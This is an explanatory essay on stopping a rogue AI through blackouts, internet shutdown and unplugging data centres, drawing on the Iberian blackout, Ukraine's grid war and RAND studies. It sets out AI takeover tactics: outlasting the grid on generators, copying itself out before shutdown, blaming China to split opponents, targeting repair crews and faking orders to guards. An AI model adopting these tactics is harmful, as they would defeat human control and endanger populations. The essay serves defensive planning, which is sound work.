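At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity, although nobody had attacked the grid. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises an investigation by 49 experts, who traced the blackout to a combination of problems, many of them in controlling voltage. Voltage rose quickly in Spain, power stations disconnected, and the failure spread from one to the next.

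During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, some services stopped at once, while others ran on batteries for a few hours. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) gives the times in the first three rows below. The last row is a typical figure for diesel generators, from *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (BeBeez, 2025).

| Time after the grid fails | What stops |
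|---|---|
| At once | Trains, metros, lifts, traffic lights, card payments |
| About 2 hours | Mobile data |
| About 4 hours | Mobile phone calls |
| 24 to 48 hours | Data centres that get no more fuel |

Rescuers evacuated 35,000 passengers from stranded trains, according to Power Technology. Hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia used generators to keep critical patients alive and postponed routine work. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* describes how heavy phone use in Portugal forced mobile operators to ration the power left in their backup batteries.

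Engineers had restored 55 per cent of Spain's supply by 22:55 that evening, according to *Blackout in Spain*, and about 99 per cent by 07:00 the next morning. Most accounts put the blackout at around ten hours, but emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out* puts it at 23 hours, probably because Spain's last customers did not get power back until 11:00 the next day.

Officials reported eight deaths from the blackout, four of them caused by fires, carbon monoxide or similar dangers of improvised heat, light and power. To look for deaths that officials had missed, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout. Over three days, Spain had 167 more deaths than they predicted, mostly among women aged 85 and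 over, though the true excess could be anywhere from 28 to 300. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths, with a range that included zero.

Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. The weather was also mild. Earlier research they cite found that accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by a quarter during the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States.

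Most data centres switched to backup power and kept working, according to *SPARC* (2026), a study of how grid failures spread to the internet. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to each other, traffic fell by 33 to 70 per cent within minutes, then settled at the level of an ordinary night. Millions of people had lost their connections, but the routers and servers were still running.

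Several hours into the blackout, however, backup diesel generators began to fail at one large data centre. Hohlfeld and his colleagues found that these failures disturbed internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had. Refuelling was difficult everywhere, because petrol stations could not pump fuel and tanker lorries got stuck in traffic.

An AI running in those data centres would have lost very little on the first day, while the people trying to stop it would have lost train service, access to their money and then phone service. Blacking out a whole region is therefore a poor way to fight an AI, unless people can last longer without power than its generators can run. Cutting the power to one data centre and leaving it on in the surrounding towns would be much better.

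### Four years of attacks on Ukraine's grid

Ukraine shows how people cope when the power keeps failing. Russia began systematically bombing Ukraine's power stations and substations in October 2022. In January 2026, Russian strikes left nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, about half the city's total, without heating in freezing weather. The mayor urged residents to leave if they had somewhere warmer to go.

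The attacks intensified again that autumn. On 3 November 2026, Russia hit a substation that a nuclear power plant relied on, in what Culverwell calls the biggest attack on Ukraine's energy system that year (*Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, 2026). Several regions had emergency blackouts and Kyiv lost its water (Mukhina, *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine's energy system*, 2026). Five days later, 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region had no electricity (RFE/RL, *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*). Russia attacked the energy grid 128 times in a single week, or about 18 times a day (Мирний, *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week*, 2026).

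Ukrainians have organised themselves around the blackouts. Grid companies publish timetables showing when each district will have power. Towns open heated shelters where people can charge their phones, shops and households run generators, and allied governments send transformers. Repair crews stop work during air raids and return after the all-clear. These measures don't help everyone equally. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes a woman's fears for her mother in Kyiv, whose apartment building depends on electricity. In a tower block, a power cut can stop the lift, the water and the heating at once.

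The struggle has become a race between damage and repair. By November 2026, Russia was hitting equipment again before crews could finish mending it, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*. Parts of the country had all-day blackouts, as Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*. A simple formula shows why the repair crews matter so much:

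share of supply missing = share knocked out each week ÷ share of the damage repaired each week

Suppose attacks knock out 5 per cent of a country's normal electricity supply every week. If crews repair half of all outstanding damage each week, the country ends up with a shortage of about 10 per cent. If they repair only a tenth of it, the shortage grows to 50 per cent, although the attacks are no heavier. An AI could therefore do as much harm by killing or misdirecting repair crews as by sending more drones. Similarly, people attacking an AI's power supply would gain a great deal if the technicians who repaired it stopped work, as long as the AI had no robots to replace them.

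Four years of blackouts have not made Ukraine surrender. An AI that attacked a country's grid could not count on a quick surrender either, even in winter. But Ukraine has a working government, and it imports electricity, fuel and spare parts from countries that Russia is not bombing. If an AI attacked every country's grid, there would be no safe neighbour to send transformers.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

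The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in a single run, and most of the others were policy analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers and had to agree on what to recommend.

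In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players found that almost everything depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop China moving elsewhere, for example against Taiwan |
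| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so wrongly blaming China for an AI's attacks could deprive people of the cooperation they most needed. A rogue AI would therefore have a strong reason to make its attacks look Chinese in Washington and American in Beijing. The Spaniards took advantage of existing conflicts between the Aztecs and their enemies, but an AI might be able to start a conflict between its opponents.

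The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They wanted to better defend critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have broken into, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems the government would need to organise any counterattack.

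In every run, the players wanted to shut down the dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems the attacker could reach, or which ones were in use across the country. Private companies own most of these machines, and foreign manufacturers made many of them, so officials would have to find and persuade many firms within days. A shutdown command sent by software might also fail on a machine the AI already controlled. Some players therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines, but others worried about security and civil rights if so many products had them.

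Shutting everything down would remove the need to choose which systems to cut off, but it would also stop ambulances and water pumps. The players asked for estimates of the harm their emergency measures would do, but nobody had any.

They also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy robots and other machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Two groups discussed this, and neither reached agreement. The disagreement matters because millions of people with hammers are the only force that a hacker can't disable, but they can't tell by looking whether a delivery robot is taking orders from the AI.

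The exercise can't show who would win. Its designers decided that the agents would spread worldwide before anyone identified them, which made the players' pessimism almost inevitable. But the players also lacked some fairly ordinary things that governments could prepare before an attack, such as a list of vulnerable systems, backup communications and an agreed plan.

### Three drastic options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examines what a government could do if an AI had already spread around the world. He considers three options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumes an AI so dangerous that people would accept terrible damage to stop it.

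The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a piece of metal one centimetre long could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic components. Longer wires collect more energy. Walls weaken the pulse, and a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce it to about a tenth of its strength.

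A high explosion affects a huge area, but most of it only weakly. Vermeer estimates that each one would deliver more than 75 per cent of the maximum strength to about 100,000 square kilometres. The number needed is then easy to estimate:

explosions needed = area to cover ÷ area each one covers strongly

The contiguous United States has an area of about eight million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer's estimate is 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each pulse, and nobody knows how long that takes.

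Even then, the pulses might do more harm to people than to the AI. Large data centres are often in buildings that weaken a pulse, while power lines run in the open for hundreds of kilometres. People could lose their electricity, water and communications, and the AI could restore itself from a protected copy. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that if people know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power there.

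His second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not spread or coordinate its copies. People could try this in three ways:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of these companies would have to do so together, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine of them are American. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most addresses would keep working for about a day.
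- Engineers could disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 cables, though disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

A shutdown could hurt people more than the AI. The address directory, for example, translates names that people can remember into the numbers that computers use, and Vermeer calls it "a solution to a human problem". An AI could store the numbers instead. It might also find routes through satellites and private cables after most people had lost their connections. Banks, hospitals and power companies would be in serious trouble, and the people trying to remove the AI would have to organise without the internet. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and they would still have to find and delete it.

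Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter/killer AI could have an important advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

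Using another program to fight a rogue AI would do the least damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to work, but nobody has built such a program. One capable of defeating a rogue AI may need so much freedom that it could go rogue itself. Restrictions would make it safer but might also make it fail. If it had an off switch, the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer suggests using several methods together, but doubts that even this would be enough. He mainly concludes that people should prevent such a crisis and plan their response in advance. Another RAND paper, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, is more hopeful about defence. It argues that engineers could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI.

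### Unplugging data centres one at a time

Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because he was looking for options with global reach. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to the most obvious way of stopping an AI. A large population would also be most useful for local action, since people already live and work near every data centre. Its success would depend on how many sites the AI needs.

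AI computing is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. A few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own most of the chips. The largest AI sites in 2026 each use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

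The earlier estimates of how many copies an AI could run also imply how much electricity those copies would need. The table assumes that each copy needs 10¹³ operations per second and that each Nvidia H100-class chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Copies running at once | Chips | Electricity | Where they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 47 kilowatts | One room with a diesel generator |
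| 1.3 million | 43,000 | 60 megawatts | One large data centre |
| 300 million | 10 million | 14 gigawatts | 14 of the largest sites |

An AI population the size of a large country's would be impossible to hide, because it would use more than half as much electricity as Spain was using just before the blackout, and gigawatt data centres are easy to find on satellite photographs. A thousand copies, however, could run undetected almost anywhere. Unplugging the large sites would therefore probably not destroy the AI, but it could reduce it from a vast workforce to a small number of hidden copies. That might be enough, because people can overpower an AI without deleting every copy.

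A grid company can often disconnect one large customer, such as a data centre, without cutting off its neighbours. The data centre's staff can also shut down its machines from inside. If people controlled the grid and had the staff on their side, they could stop a data centre in minutes or hours.

Backup generators would keep the AI running for a while after people cut its grid power. If the generators had enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours, people would have to block fuel deliveries for that long, which means controlling the roads around the site. Some of the largest AI data centres have their own gas-fired generators, so they could run without the grid. People would have to cut off the gas too, which might also cut off homes on the same pipeline.

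The AI could use this time to escape. Vox points out that current models already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to other servers. If an AI's files came to one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them in about 13 minutes. People would therefore need to cut the network connection before the power, or at the same time. But a copy needs chips to run on, so if people held most of the world's large data centres, the AI would have very little computing power wherever it sent its files.

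Spreading across several countries would protect the AI better, because governments would have to act together. Suppose it ran in 14 equal sites under different authorities, and each authority had a 90 per cent chance of shutting its site down in time. All 14 would succeed only 23 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁴), but on average the AI would still lose 90 per cent of its computing power. It would be far stronger if one powerful government protected it, since that government might have half the sites and an army to guard them.

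Guards are a serious obstacle only if they are loyal to the AI. In 2026, human security staff and police protect data centres. They have families in the towns outside, and many would probably let the grid company in if their own government ordered it. They might hesitate if the AI could fake that order, or if they believed the site kept a hospital running. Armed robots would have no families to consider, but they would need power and maintenance, so people could besiege a site without storming it.

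Shutting down data centres would hurt people too, because the same data centres run services they use every day. Karnofsky expects a clever AI to avoid a fight until it has a base that people can't easily unplug. A society that relies on AI for its payments and medical care would be slow to attack one. Governments could reduce the harm by keeping essential services on separate computers and practising how to run them by hand. Without this preparation, officials might spend the hours when the AI is most vulnerable arguing about which services people could do without.

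### Why survival is not victory

Even if every attempt to shut the AI down failed, killing everyone might still be very hard. In a separate study, which Vermeer describes in Scientific American, he and two colleagues at RAND tested the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

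Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, and the team thought some people would survive even if an AI launched them all. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone if the AI also found a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing enough of certain powerful greenhouse gases.

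To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the weapons or factories involved, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of these. The ability to operate after a collapse is the hardest to acquire, since today's AIs could not maintain their own power stations. Even an AI that could not cause extinction could still take everything else from people.

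The advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study underestimates the danger. The group argues that once an AI has control, it can take as long as it likes. The AI could order some people to kill others, or trick a few into building weapons. On this view, it would not need a single plan that kills billions of people at once, because the survivors of one attempt would still be under its control when it made the next.

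Being widely dispersed would help people survive but not take back control. If 800,000 people were left, spread evenly over the world's land, each would have almost 190 square kilometres, and they would struggle to find one another, let alone capture a data centre. An AI could also win with all eight billion people still alive, if it ran the army, the courts and the power stations and nobody could remove it.
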